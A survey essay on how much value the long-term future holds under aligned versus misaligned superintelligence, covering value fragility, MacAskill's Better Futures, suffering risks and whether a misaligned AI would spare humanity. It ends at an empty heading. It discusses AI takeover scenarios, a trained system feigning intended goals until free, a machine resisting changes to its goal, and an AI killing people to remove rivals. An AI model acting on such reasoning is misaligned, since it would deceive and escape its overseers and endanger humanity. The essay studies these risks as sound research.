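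In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky claims that any future without a detailed inheritance from human morals will contain almost nothing of worth. Soares's view seems more moderate, since he gives random aliens with superintelligence nearly an even chance of producing a "pretty good" future or better. Evolution may have given them feelings and social bonds somewhat like ours. His pessimism is therefore much more about how people now make AI than about non-human minds in general.

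### Learning values as machines learn faces

Katja Grace, lead author of the 2023 survey of AI researchers, argues in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) that Yudkowsky tests for the wrong kind of error. She agrees that removing a whole component of human values could be disastrous, but says human faces are fragile in the same way, since a face without a nose does not look like a face. Yet machines that learn faces from photographs almost never leave out the nose. She recalls seeing one generated face made of neon green goo, and expects that developers could make such failures very rare if they cared to.

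Grace argues that a person writing down human values from memory may leave out boredom, just as a child drawing a face from memory may leave out the nose. In 2009 it was natural to imagine programmers writing such a list. A system that learns from many examples makes smaller errors spread across everything it learns, and she sees little reason to think these would be catastrophic.

Defenders of the fragility argument reply that understanding values is different from adopting them. A face generator shows that machines can learn complicated human concepts, but Yudkowsky already expects a superintelligence to understand morality in detail and doubts that it would care. Grace partly agrees, allowing that training might accidentally produce a system that understands its situation and pretends to have the intended goals until it is free to pursue its own, which could be almost anything. She is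 optimistic if developers can avoid creating such systems.

The other reply is that a generator and an optimizer use what they have learned differently. A generator produces typical faces, while an optimizer searches for whatever scores highest, including options unlike anything in its training data, so it may find a rare case where what it learned is wrong. Cross and colleagues illustrate this with a machine that controls two railway switches while two trains approach a junction.

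| Setting of the switches | Value to people | Value to the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only the second train turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only the first train turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The machine agrees with people about three of the four settings but chooses the crash. Twenty switches would give about a million settings, so a guarantee of at most one error per million would still allow a fatal one. Cross and colleagues prove a stronger result for a world that varies continuously. However strict the limit on the error rate, some goal will meet it and still rank the worst possible state highest. Such a goal can match human values almost everywhere but assign very high value to a tiny region around that state.

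The theorem proves that such goals exist, but does not show how often training would produce them. Cross and colleagues admit that their spike is not a natural thing for a network to learn. Cross (2026) notes in *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic?* that the obvious way to estimate its probability, assuming that training favours simple goals, can give an answer as high or as low as one likes, depending on how one measures simplicity. A guarantee that the machine's values never differ much from human ones in any situation would exclude the worst cases, but Cross doubts that anyone could provide it.

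Grace's second point is that there is a range of acceptable human values. People would probably still disagree after long reflection, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the reflection went. If an AI's values fell within that range, the result should be no worse, on average, than a future run by other people. She asks for a concrete example of values that are close to human ones yet disastrous, and whether such an AI would have a slightly different idea of justice or prefer satisfaction a little too much to joy.

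AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* gives a possible example of how a small difference in values can become enormous. Classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, net of suffering, while negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups often think in similar ways and read the same blogs. With unlimited power, however, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss and negative utilitarians would leave it empty. But both groups are human, so the example also suggests that a future under human control could look worthless to many humans.

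Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, argue that existing work already answers her objections, or that slightly changing the argument for AI risk avoids them. They think current alignment techniques are probably inadequate. This is compatible with much of what Grace says, since she claims only that the required accuracy is unknown and might be attainable.

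### More than one optimizer, or weaker ones

The mind without boredom and the maker of cubes each pursue one goal with perfect consistency, and nothing restrains them. Grace points out that no physical system can fully behave this way, because working out the best possible action takes too much computation. She calls real systems pseudo-agents, which push towards a goal without always maximizing it. For example, a household robot might follow a huge list of reflexes, such as moving north whenever it is in the hallway. It could keep a house tidy without inventing a new way of tidying or trying to improve itself.

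If a strict maximizer does damage whenever its instructions are slightly wrong, customers who cannot state exactly what they want have good reason to buy a milder AI. Grace imagines an AI that tries to make Walmart profitable. It plans and forecasts as a good manager would, but it does not invent nanotechnology to control everyone's brains.

The outcome therefore depends heavily on how superintelligence arises. According to *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments*, a system that rewrites itself explosively is likely to end up as a maximizer. Trust and reliability will have more influence if many weaker AIs gradually build their own replacements.

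Companies also have a commercial reason to build AI that isn't just a list of reflexes, since such a list won't find routes to a new drug that no human has considered. A machine that could settle distant galaxies without supervision would also need to find new routes by itself. Grace's mild machines might never try to take the reachable universe, in which case people would still decide what to do with it. Her objection is therefore a reason to think an AI takeover is less likely, but not a reason to expect a better world after one.

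Several superintelligences might also hold one another in check, which would prevent any one of them from taking everything but would not make their goals worthwhile. If one wanted titanium cubes, another copper wire and a third to calculate digits of pi, they could divide the galaxies peacefully and leave every galaxy without joy. A balance of power helps if one of the powers has good values, or if humans remain strong enough to bargain.

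People could also correct a machine over time. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an incomplete goal can still produce gains if the human regularly updates it. In their example, the designers would notice well-being declining and add it to the goal. Cross and colleagues favour designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers, which choose from a top fraction of the available actions instead of always taking the best one. Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, criticizes one of the book's central arguments. His own plan for safety relies on controlling an AI's options as well as its motives, well enough for people to use its labour. A machine controlled this way could be safe with far fewer human values than one that ruled alone.

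All these safeguards require the machine to accept them. If it expects people to change its goal, it has a reason to stop them, because the change would make its present goal less likely to be achieved. Cross and colleagues share this worry about maximizers and recommend milder designs partly because such designs might be easier to redirect. The safeguards could still work if people installed them before the machine could resist and kept them in place as it grew more capable.

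### The premise that carries the most weight

The claim about training matters most, because even a single unrestrained optimizer would use the universe well if training gave it good values. Dividing power among several machines would save very little if training gave all of them values that nobody would endorse. Grace does not deny that human values are complex, so her main disagreement with Yudkowsky and Soares is about how closely a trained machine's values would match human values.

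The answer affects how much we gain from alignment. Suppose an aligned superintelligence would achieve 0.9 of the value of the best attainable future. If every misaligned one produced a wasteland worth 0, the gain would be 0.9. If half of them were instead near misses of the kind Grace describes, each worth 0.6, the average value of misalignment would be 0.3 and the gain would fall to 0.6. Alignment would still be worth a great deal, but it would no longer be accurate to say that "almost everything" is lost without it.

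## The view that an aligned superintelligence would not be enough

Soares thinks a strong utopia is nearly certain once people have a superintelligence that pursues what they would ideally want. The philosopher William MacAskill thinks people could keep control of their machines, avoid every obvious catastrophe and still achieve less than a tenth of what is possible. Some writers who give special weight to suffering fear that a civilization with human values could fill space with so much misery that an empty universe would be better. MacAskill and these writers accept that misaligned AI is dangerous, but they also doubt that *V(aligned)*, the value of the future if alignment succeeds, is as high as Soares expects.

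### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays for the research organisation Forethought, divides the value of the future into two factors. Surviving, or *S*, is the probability of avoiding a future worth roughly nothing. Extinction this century would count as a failure to survive, and so would a permanent takeover by an AI with worthless goals. Flourishing, or *F*, is how good the future is on average if humanity survives, as a share of the best attainable. Then

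*expected value = S × F*

For illustration, MacAskill sets *S* at 80% and *F* at 10%, which are close to his own views.

| Change | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 × 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Remove all risk to survival | 1 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Raise flourishing from 10% to 12.5% | 0.8 × 0.125 | 0.10 |
| Reach the best future whenever humanity survives | 0.8 × 1 | 0.80 |

Raising flourishing by two and a half percentage points therefore does as much good as removing all risk to survival. Perfect flourishing would add 0.72, 36 times as much as perfect safety.

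That ratio equals *S*(1 − *F*) ÷ *F*(1 − *S*) and is very sensitive to both inputs. It is 361 if *S* is 95% and *F* is 5%, but 1 whenever the two are equal. Someone who gives humanity a 5% chance of surviving, and expects survivors to achieve 10% of what is possible, should consider survival the bigger problem. MacAskill concedes in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* that his argument fails for readers who think catastrophe very likely. In the paper's LessWrong discussion, he puts his own estimate of the risk a little below the 20% in his example.

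Securing a flourishing future may be a bigger problem than ensuring survival, but it may also be harder to solve. MacAskill considers this the weakest point in his case, and claims only that work on flourishing has roughly the same priority as work on survival. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), which he wrote with Philip Trammell, reaches the same conclusion. Trammell had earlier pointed out that a world that needs saving from extinction is probably badly coordinated, so its future may be worse than average even if it is saved.

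### Why a great future is a small target

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse begin with a future that sounds hard to improve, which they call a "common-sense utopia". At any time, a hundred billion people live on Earth or beyond. They are very happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. Bargaining has replaced war, and animals hardly suffer.

MacAskill and Moorhouse use gambles to measure how good a future is. A future has half the value of the best attainable one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between that best future and extinction. By "best" they mean roughly the luckiest one in ten thousand of the ways things could go. They disagree with the strong intuition, described in *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of their argument, that a guaranteed common-sense utopia is better than a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction.

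One argument for this view is that people often fail to notice a moral catastrophe while living through it. Even the victims of slavery did not always see that it was wrong. Today, farms keep tens of billions of animals a year in misery, which may outweigh most or all of the gains in human well-being. Opponents of abortion would point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and cosmopolitans to the millions of children who die of easily preventable diseases. Nearly everyone can find some enormous moral fault with the present, so a future that its inhabitants love might have one too.

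Wealth and freedom would not settle several choices on which moral views disagree sharply:

| Possible future | View on which it loses most of the attainable value |
|---|---|
| A small population of very happy people | Value is the sum of everyone's well-being. |
| Digital minds get the vote and soon outnumber humans | Human values have special importance. |
| Machines in permanent bliss fill the galaxies | Knowledge, friendship and autonomy matter as well as pleasure. |
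| People lead rich lives full of effort and achievement | Only pleasure matters, and the same matter could produce far more of it. |
| Civilization settles every star | Most of the cosmos should remain a nature reserve. |
| Civilization leaves most stars alone | A planet of flourishing lives is better than barren rock. |

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the results of such choices multiply together. In one of their examples, a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87 on six factors. The average is 0.78, but the score of 0.03 brings the product down to 0.02.

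They also offer a toy model in which a future's value is found by multiplying several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, three in four are worth less than 0.034, and one in a thousand is worth 0.48 or more. The average is about 6.5% of that 0.48, which is close to MacAskill's own estimate of flourishing.

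The model's low estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the five factors are independent. They may not be, since a civilization wise enough to treat digital minds well might also be wise about population and nature. If all five always moved together, the average future would achieve about 17% of the value of the best one. The number of factors matters even more. With ten independent factors, the average would be about 0.1%, and nobody knows how many there are. The model shows how one mistake could ruin an otherwise excellent future, but it doesn't show how likely that is.

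### Theories of value that are hard to satisfy

MacAskill and Moorhouse call a moral theory "fussy" if few futures come close to the best by its standards, and "easygoing" if many do. They argue that most plausible theories are fussy.

On theories where value grows in proportion to resources, a civilization could come near the best future only by using most of the available matter. A perfect society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one part in 20 billion of the value available in the reachable universe. The civilization would probably also have to use that matter for almost exactly the right thing, because the best uses may be far better than nearly all the others. In a survey that MacAskill and Moorhouse cite, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Minds unlike ours might have a much wider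 range.

One way to avoid this conclusion is to hold that value has an upper limit, which a common-sense utopia might nearly reach. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, it makes little practical difference. The universe is probably enormous and full of other civilizations, so humanity can change the total value only slightly. Over such a small range, a curve that eventually flattens is almost straight, so the value humanity adds still grows almost in proportion to the resources it uses.

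The limit could instead apply to the difference that humanity makes. The result then depends on how one combines good and bad things:

- **Separately, each with its own limit.** Suppose a happy civilization around one star reaches more than half of the limit on goods. By symmetry, one star's worth of misery reaches more than half of the limit on bads. The reachable universe has about 10²² stars. A civilization could fill them all with happiness and still achieve less than half of the best value if it used one part in 10²² badly.
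- **Together, with one limit on the balance.** This makes a great future much easier to reach, but small changes can have absurd effects. If a million galaxies of misery exactly cancelled out several million of happiness, the total would be worth no more than extinction. Adding a utopia around a single star would then make it nearly perfect.

MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore regard the easygoing version as implausible, partly because it conflicts with intuition in extreme cases. But they have already asked readers to give up a strong intuition about common-sense utopia. A reader could reasonably trust that intuition about happy people more than the one about balancing galaxies.

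Someone unsure which theory is right might average across them. In one of MacAskill and Moorhouse's examples, a person gives a one-third probability to each of three theories, which value common-sense utopia at 0.8, 0.8 and 0.0001. The average is 0.53. But this assumes that the difference in value between extinction and the best future is the same on all three theories. If the difference is far larger on the third theory, as they think likely, the average falls towards 0.0001. They also compare a safe plan that would probably produce common-sense utopia with a risky one that has a 70% chance of a near-perfect future and a 10% chance of dystopia. Which plan ranks higher depends on the method of averaging, and they do not claim to know which method is right.

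### Whether people would agree or trade

People can hit a small target if they aim at it. Very few arrangements of metal can fly, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build things that fly. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether most people would eventually aim at the best future, or whether a minority who did could bring it about by trading with the rest.

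Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that present agreement will last. Nearly everyone values health and wealth, but mostly because these help with almost any goal. With better technology, a person who values only pleasure and one who values getting what we want would choose increasingly different lives. They compare moral reflection to a walk, in which two people who set out from the same place in slightly different directions are still close after ten metres but far apart after a hundred miles.

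Superintelligent advisers could correct factual mistakes and bad reasoning, but people might ignore them or ask only for advice that fits their existing beliefs, as politicians often do. Greater wealth might make people more generous, because there is only so much a person can enjoy, but the evidence for this is weak so far. Billionaires own around $16 trillion, which would yield about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income.

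Moral philosophy also gives little reason to expect people's values to converge. If there are objective moral facts, most people may find them strange and decline to act on them. If there are none, people who start with different values have little reason to end up with the same ones. Even two people who want the greatest possible happiness would have to agree on which experiences are best and what kind of brain produces them most efficiently. Coherent extrapolated volition faces the same difficulty.

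This argument also weakens the contrast between humans and machines, so human control guarantees less than it seems to. Moorhouse and MacAskill find it increasingly hard to believe the common assumption that humans would agree with one another after enough reflection, while AIs and aliens would not. If something about the world leads thinkers towards the right values, it might lead machines there too. Otherwise, agreement among humans would have to come from their shared nature, which is probably not specific enough to produce it.

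They are more hopeful about trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, and a minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority all the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted. Groups could also share resources. If one values bliss and another wisdom, they could create minds that have both. Superintelligence might help by finding such bargains and making contracts that nobody could break.

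Trade works less well between groups that all want as much matter as possible for different purposes. People with the right values also need something to offer, which they are unlikely to have if a few rulers hold all the power. A majority could also ban the things a minority values most. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore consider trade the most likely route to a great future, but far from reliable. MacAskill once put the probability of flourishing at less than 1%. The arguments about convergence and trade raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and closer study lowered it to between 5% and 10%.

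### Viatopia

If nobody knows what the best future looks like, designing one now would be a mistake. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill instead proposes aiming for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which society can find its own way to something close to the best future. He compares this approach to that of a teenager who doesn't know what career to choose but knows that a good education will keep options open.

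MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and try to build it, but past utopias often look terrible to later generations. Others prefer to fix the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks this would be inadequate when superintelligence arrives, because many huge problems would come at once and people would face choices such as whether to hurry towards cures for disease or slow down for safety.

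His provisional list of what a viatopia needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, a very low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. It also includes institutions that keep many futures possible, encourage people to reflect on their values and help better arguments win. One version of viatopia is the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord in which humanity first makes itself safe and then takes time to work out what a good future would be.

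The proposal is deliberately vague, and its parts can conflict. Keeping options open means allowing people to change course, but a viatopia must also be stable enough that nobody can easily overthrow it. Someone would have to decide whether a given change counts as reflection or sabotage.

### Objections to *Better Futures*

In the comments on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, an alignment researcher doubts that the answers matter yet. The researcher argues that, whatever the best future is, people should first solve alignment and make sure that someone well-intentioned controls the resulting superintelligence. A long reflection could then settle the rest. The reply is that the questions do matter, although it is still unclear how much anyone can do about them. The researcher's plan contains much of MacAskill's case, because it requires both a technical solution and someone in control who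 is willing to let humanity reflect.

Bostrom's "maxipok" principle, that people who care about the long term should concentrate on avoiding existential catastrophe, is also disputed. In Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that the principle would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either excellent or close to worthless, but that many futures fall in between. A commenter on *Against Maxipok* replies that early decisions that confine humanity to less than 10% of its potential value are themselves existential catastrophes. This is partly a disagreement about words, but under the commenter's definition, humanity's chance of avoiding catastrophe would be far below 80%, and much of the work that MacAskill recommends would count as reducing existential risk.

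*Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* criticizes people concerned with the far future for shifting their focus away from extinction risk without writing much to justify the change, and names a paper by MacAskill as the main exception.

James Brobin objects in *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* that the toy model cannot represent a future worse than nothing, because it multiplies numbers between 0 and 1. Brobin thinks it would be easy to produce such a future, for example by spreading suffering wildlife through the universe, ignoring the interests of digital minds or punishing wrongdoers excessively. Giving humanity more power could then do harm. MacAskill says that he concentrated on improving good futures, and that preventing terrible ones might be the top priority according to some values. But if terrible futures are likely enough, they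 also change the estimate of flourishing.

### How human expansion could create suffering

In *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor drew attention to futures with far more suffering than has ever occurred on Earth. Such a future could also contain a great deal of happiness. If Bostrom's 10³⁸ simulated minds filled the Virgo Supercluster and only one in a trillion lived in torment, there would be 10²⁶ tormented minds, about a thousand trillion times the number of humans ever born.

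Whether this would make the whole future bad depends on how much suffering counts relative to happiness. Suppose a civilization uses a fraction of its resources in ways that produce suffering and the rest in ways that produce equally intense happiness. If suffering counts *w* times as much as happiness, the two cancel out when that fraction is 1 ÷ (1 + *w*).

| Weight of suffering compared with happiness | Share of resources at which they cancel out |
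|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

MacAskill's draft estimate of the weight is between 4 and 10. He also expects people to miss opportunities for happiness more often than they create misery. Brian Tomasik, who gives much greater weight to suffering, estimated in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) a roughly 70% chance that human colonization of space would cause more suffering than it prevented. Because many other people care deeply about humanity's future in space, he favours a compromise in which they pursue it with stronger safeguards against suffering, rather than an attempt to stop them.

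**Digital minds used as tools.** An advanced civilization would run enormous numbers of programs for research and industry. Tomasik worries that some useful learning algorithms might resemble the processes that cause pain in animals. In *The Future Might Not Be So Great*, Jacy Reese Anthis (2022) argues that beings with both the power to make decisions and the capacity to be harmed usually improve their own lives. Farm animals can suffer but have no power to make decisions, and digital workers might be in the same position. Moorhouse and MacAskill add that designers could make digital minds that never complain, so there might be no protests like those that helped end earlier injustices.

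Most wild animals produce far more young than can survive, so many of the young die soon after birth, often painfully. People who love nature might take ecosystems to other planets or simulate them in detail, which would reproduce the suffering. How much this matters depends largely on whether small animals such as insects can suffer, which nobody knows.

**Conflict.** Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat huge numbers of them unless Bob gives up some of his resources. Bob must then either lose resources he could have used well or risk Alice doing what he most wants to prevent. On theories that give suffering extra weight, a few such threats could destroy most of the future's value even if nearly everything else went well. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore want strong protection against threats, even if it requires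 considerable sacrifices.

Soares doubts that anyone would set out to create a strong dystopia, but some people want others to suffer, out of sadism, revenge or a belief in harsh punishment. This is a reason to care who controls an obedient superintelligence, since one that obeyed such a person would give them more power to cause suffering than any past tyrant had.

### Almost aligned

Grace's near misses lose some of the future's value, but Tomasik argues in *Astronomical Suffering from Slightly Misaligned Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that a near miss could be much worse than a complete failure. A superintelligence that wants titanium cubes has little reason to create minds, except as tools. One that has learned most human values would fill the universe with minds, and a mistake about what is good for them could be disastrous. For example, it might keep people alive forever because it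 values life, without understanding that they are in agony.

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), by Daniel Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI, reports a small example of such a mistake, in which a programming error reversed the sign of a model's reward. The model still wrote fluent English, but it learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked lowest. The researchers were asleep during the training run and noticed the problem only when it was over. To produce what people disliked so reliably, the model needed a good measure of it, and that measure came from an attempt to please them.

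A simple calculation shows how bad a near miss would have to be for alignment research to do more harm than good. Suppose the research moves ten percentage points of probability away from cube-makers, which are worth 0 on a scale where the best future is worth 1. Eight points go to full success, worth 0.9, and two go to near misses. The added chance of success raises the expected value by 0.072, so the research does harm on balance only if a near miss is worse than −3.6. That may be hard to imagine for someone who weighs suffering and happiness equally, but not for someone who gives suffering ten times the weight.

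The two-point figure is a guess, and real training errors may rarely be as simple as a reversed sign. Still, the danger is a reason for developers to choose designs in which a small error would produce something useless rather than cruel. People with ordinary views about suffering would also have reason to want this.

### The case that survival is good on balance

Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018) defend human survival in *The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive*. They accept that projecting today's world into space gives no clear answer about whether the future would be good, because so many farmed and wild animals suffer. Their case rests mainly on what future people would want and be able to do.

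Most people have at least some concern for others, and very few want suffering for its own sake. Better technology should make it easier to act on that concern. For example, a society that can grow meat without animals needs only a slight dislike of cruelty to close its livestock farms. If people deliberately use some of their resources to create good lives, and suffering is mostly an unwanted side effect, good should eventually outweigh bad.

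Brauner and Grosse-Holz also argue that humanity's survival keeps options open, because later generations can still decide not to settle the galaxies, whereas extinction is final. Humans might also be able to relieve suffering that arises elsewhere. If humanity died out, another species could settle the same region, perhaps with less compassion. The international cooperation that prevents extinction could also prevent wars and other disasters that would leave survivors with worse values.

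In *A Longtermist Critique of "The Expected Value of Extinction Risk Reduction Is Positive"*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2021) argues that the conclusion is not secure across the range of reasonable moral views, especially those that prioritize preventing suffering, and that the empirical case for it is also weaker than it appears. One weakness of the argument from open options is that later generations would cancel a harmful expansion only if they were compassionate enough to recognize the harm, and such people would be unlikely to cause much of it in the first place. Anthis considers arguments on both sides and concludes that the expected value of human expansion is not highly positive. He would put more effort into improving the future and less into preventing human extinction.

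People's good intentions are probably the strongest evidence for Brauner and Grosse-Holz's optimistic argument, and factory farming is the strongest evidence against it. Most people dislike cruelty to animals, yet they have paid for it on a vast scale because it was cheap and out of sight. The optimistic argument looks strong if kindness comes to require almost no sacrifice. But if suffering minds turn out to be the most efficient workers, kindness will require a sacrifice that, judging by factory farming, many people will not make.

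Brauner and Grosse-Holz limit their conclusion to extinction from causes other than AI. An asteroid would leave Earth without a civilization, but a misaligned superintelligence might go on to settle the galaxies itself. They therefore do not directly compare an aligned superintelligence with a misaligned one.

### What this means for *V(aligned)*

On MacAskill's estimates, *V(aligned)* is about 0.05 to 0.1. His model scores a takeover by an AI with worthless goals at 0, so the gain from alignment is at most about 0.1, far below the 0.89 implied by Soares's odds. Almost all of the future's expected value would still depend on alignment, but most of the achievable value would depend on what people did after achieving it. The estimates differ partly because Soares assumes a machine that pursues what people would ideally want, while MacAskill includes futures in which machines faithfully serve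 whatever people happen to want. If MacAskill is right that people would want different things even after reflection, it may be impossible to define Soares's machine for humanity as a whole.

On the most pessimistic suffering-focused view, *V(aligned)* is below zero. Alignment could still be better than misalignment, because a misaligned superintelligence might also use suffering minds as tools, with nobody to object. If *V(aligned)* were −0.1 and *V(misaligned)* were −0.2, the gain from alignment would be 0.1. If the misaligned superintelligence built only cubes and caused no suffering, *V(misaligned)* would be zero and the gain would be −0.1. A person could therefore believe that human expansion would be bad and still have good reason to want the superintelligence behind it to be aligned.

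## The view that humanity would survive with a small share

A takeover by a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone. Vladimir Nesov, who writes on the forum LessWrong, argues in *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* (2025) that if AI development continues on its present course, machines will probably take nearly all of the reachable universe and leave people a small share. Disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses its say over the future, whether or not humans survive. In Nesov's scenario, humans survive and may live very well.

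Nesov compares people under superintelligence to animals under people. Species now die out largely because saving them takes resources, and farm animals suffer because people profit from them. A mature superintelligence would have no use for human labour or human bodies, so it would have no reason to exploit anyone, and protecting people would take almost none of its resources. To do so, it would need only a slight preference that humanity continue. Nesov thinks training on human writing, or a partly successful attempt at alignment, might produce that preference. He suggests that most people would not let a civilization of intelligent octopuses die out if saving it were safe and took almost no effort.

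Life in the human share would not have to be poor. The AIs could make almost any place pleasant, so the only limits would come from the quantity of matter, and they would appear later. Nobody in the human share could grow into a mind as powerful as the ruling AIs, and a small stock of matter and energy would run out sooner than a large one.

### What sparing Earth would cost

A superintelligence might surround the Sun with solar collectors, a structure called a Dyson sphere. To keep Earth lit, it would have to leave a gap. If *R* is Earth's radius and *d* its distance from the Sun, Earth catches this share of the Sun's light:

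*πR² ÷ 4πd² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰*

That is less than half a billionth. Since the reachable universe has about 10²² stars, the gap would deprive the machine of about 4.5 × 10⁻³² of their total output.

However, the machine might want the Sun's matter as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* (2025) points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years of Earth, and that the physical limit on a computer's speed rises with its mass. Taking the Sun apart to build a computer would leave no sunlight to share. To keep people alive, the machine would have to give up the whole star or house them somewhere else.

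The machines' largest loss from sparing humanity would probably be time. In the discussion of Soares's essay *But why would the AI kill us?*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argues that pollution and heat from rapid industrial growth threaten people more than a Dyson sphere does. He guesses that keeping Earth habitable would delay the machines by closer to a month than a year. Ord estimates that each year of waiting puts one part in 5 billion of the galaxies out of reach, so a delay that short would lose the machines an even smaller fraction.

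| What the machine gives up | Share of the reachable universe |
|---|---|
| The sunlight that falls on Earth | 4.5 × 10⁻³² |
| The whole Sun | 10⁻²² |
| One month of expansion | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| One galaxy in 4 billion | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

The machine would lose vastly more from the month's delay than from giving up the sunlight, but still less than a ten-billionth of what it could have. Delay would matter more to a machine that cared mainly about the near future. Nesov allows that a stingy machine might scan everybody and rebuild them later, or even restart humanity from genetic data and the internet's archives. In that last case everyone now alive would die, but he would still count humanity's future as preserved.

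Let *c* be the share of its resources that the machine would lose by sparing people, and *w* the value it places on their survival, as a fraction of the value it places on everything it could have. It spares them if *w* is greater than *c*. If *c* is about 10⁻¹⁰, humanity would survive with a small share for any *w* between that and, say, one in a hundred, a range of eight powers of ten. This outcome therefore seems less fragile than one commenter on Nesov's essay claims. The commenter calls the balance very fragile because a machine that cared slightly less would let people die, and one that cared slightly more would share power with them. However, the range does not include zero, and most of the dispute is about whether *w* would be zero.

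### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky (2024) answers a cruder form of the argument in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*. Some enthusiasts for faster AI development say that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would have no need of Earth. Yudkowsky compares the sunlight that falls on Earth to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault could afford to give a stranger $77, but he would need a reason to. If he spent $77 each on random projects, he would run out of money before he had funded three billion of them, and there are far more possible projects than that.

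Several readers object that Arnault has given large sums to charity. One proposes a fairer comparison, in which Arnault seizes a small company and its founder asks to keep the $77 a year it used to earn. Many rich people would agree to that. But Yudkowsky grants that Arnault would spend the money on something he cared about, and claims only that the size of his fortune does not make him care. Gwern, a writer on AI, adds that many generations of AI might precede the final superintelligence, and each could ask for a planet on the same grounds as humans.

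Soares thinks a completely indifferent machine would also have a reason to kill people. Having built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might become a rival, and killing them could be easier than watching them forever. A commenter replies that the machine could assign several superintelligent guards to every human and still use a negligible part of its resources. The danger therefore seems greatest while the machine is still weak enough for people or rival AIs to threaten it.

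### Weak kindness

The most direct motive for an AI to spare humanity would be a little kindness, which Christiano defines as a willingness to spend some resources on helping weak agents get what they want. He estimates that humans would collectively spend more than a millionth of their resources this way. Saving humanity would take an AI only about a trillionth of its resources, a share that in today's world economy comes to about $100 a year. An AI that still let humanity die would have to be about a million times less kind than people are.

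Humans are the only highly intelligent minds anyone has observed, and they have at least a little kindness. Christiano infers that such kindness cannot be extremely rare among intelligent minds. He expects a mind's preferences to be a messy collection, in which one part in a trillion could easily be concern for others. Training would be unlikely to remove such a small part, because it would seldom affect behaviour. Developers also train AI to imitate people, who are often kind, and to behave kindly. Experiments are needed to find out whether current models have acquired real concern for others in this way.

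Soares thinks making an AI care a tiny bit about humans, in the right way, would be almost as hard as aligning it completely. An AI could satisfy people's preferences by granting their wishes, and many might then ruin themselves with what they wished for, much as a teenager with unlimited power might commit to a foolish philosophy forever. Or it might care about something similar to humans and replace them with an improved version. Human kindness also comes with conditions. Soares suspects that people who met a young alien species would want to teach it the meaning of friendship before giving it what it asked for.

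Christiano answered that ordinary helpers stop when the people they are helping object. Someone who tried to be kind to a weaker species, and learned that it considered the help no better than murder, would try something else. In response, Soares changed his view slightly and came to think there was at least one chance in a thousand that a misaligned AI would keep people and warp them to suit its tastes.

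The computer scientist Wei Dai raises a worse possibility. An AI that picks up a trillionth of human kindness might also pick up a trillionth of the human enjoyment of having power over others or seeing an enemy suffer. On a scale where death is 0 and a long, happy life is 1, a 10% chance of a fate worth −10 would make being spared worse than dying. Christiano says he was arguing only against the claim that AI would be indifferent, and had set spite aside. His argument is a good reason to doubt that *w* is exactly zero, but it does not show that people would like what they got.

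### Trade with humanity

People might instead pay for their sunlight. Some optimists appeal to David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage, according to which two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at producing everything. Yudkowsky gives an example:

| Hours of work needed | Freedonia | Sylvania |
|---|---|---|
| To make 10 hot dogs | 6 | 10 |
| To make 15 buns | 4 | 10 |
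| To supply itself with 30 of each | 26 | 50 |
| To have 30 of each after trading 30 buns for 15 hot dogs | 25 | 45 |

Both countries save work by trading, although Freedonia is faster at both tasks. But the law compares trading only with leaving the other country alone, not with taking its land. After the car arrived, horses could still work, but their work often no longer paid for their hay. Similarly, trading with humans would be better for a superintelligence than taking Earth's sunlight only if humans could use that light to produce more of what it valued than it could itself. Yudkowsky thinks it would be odd if they could. Soares makes the same point about human bodies, which the superintelligence could rearrange into something more useful than a trading partner.

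People would have more to offer before they switched the machine on. They could agree to switch it on only if it would later give them part of the universe. Soares objects that this bargain works only if they can see in the machine's mind whether it will keep its word. If they are guessing, they will also switch on machines that break the bargain and keep everything. He thinks anyone who could read an artificial mind this well could probably build an aligned one.

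### Trade across possible worlds

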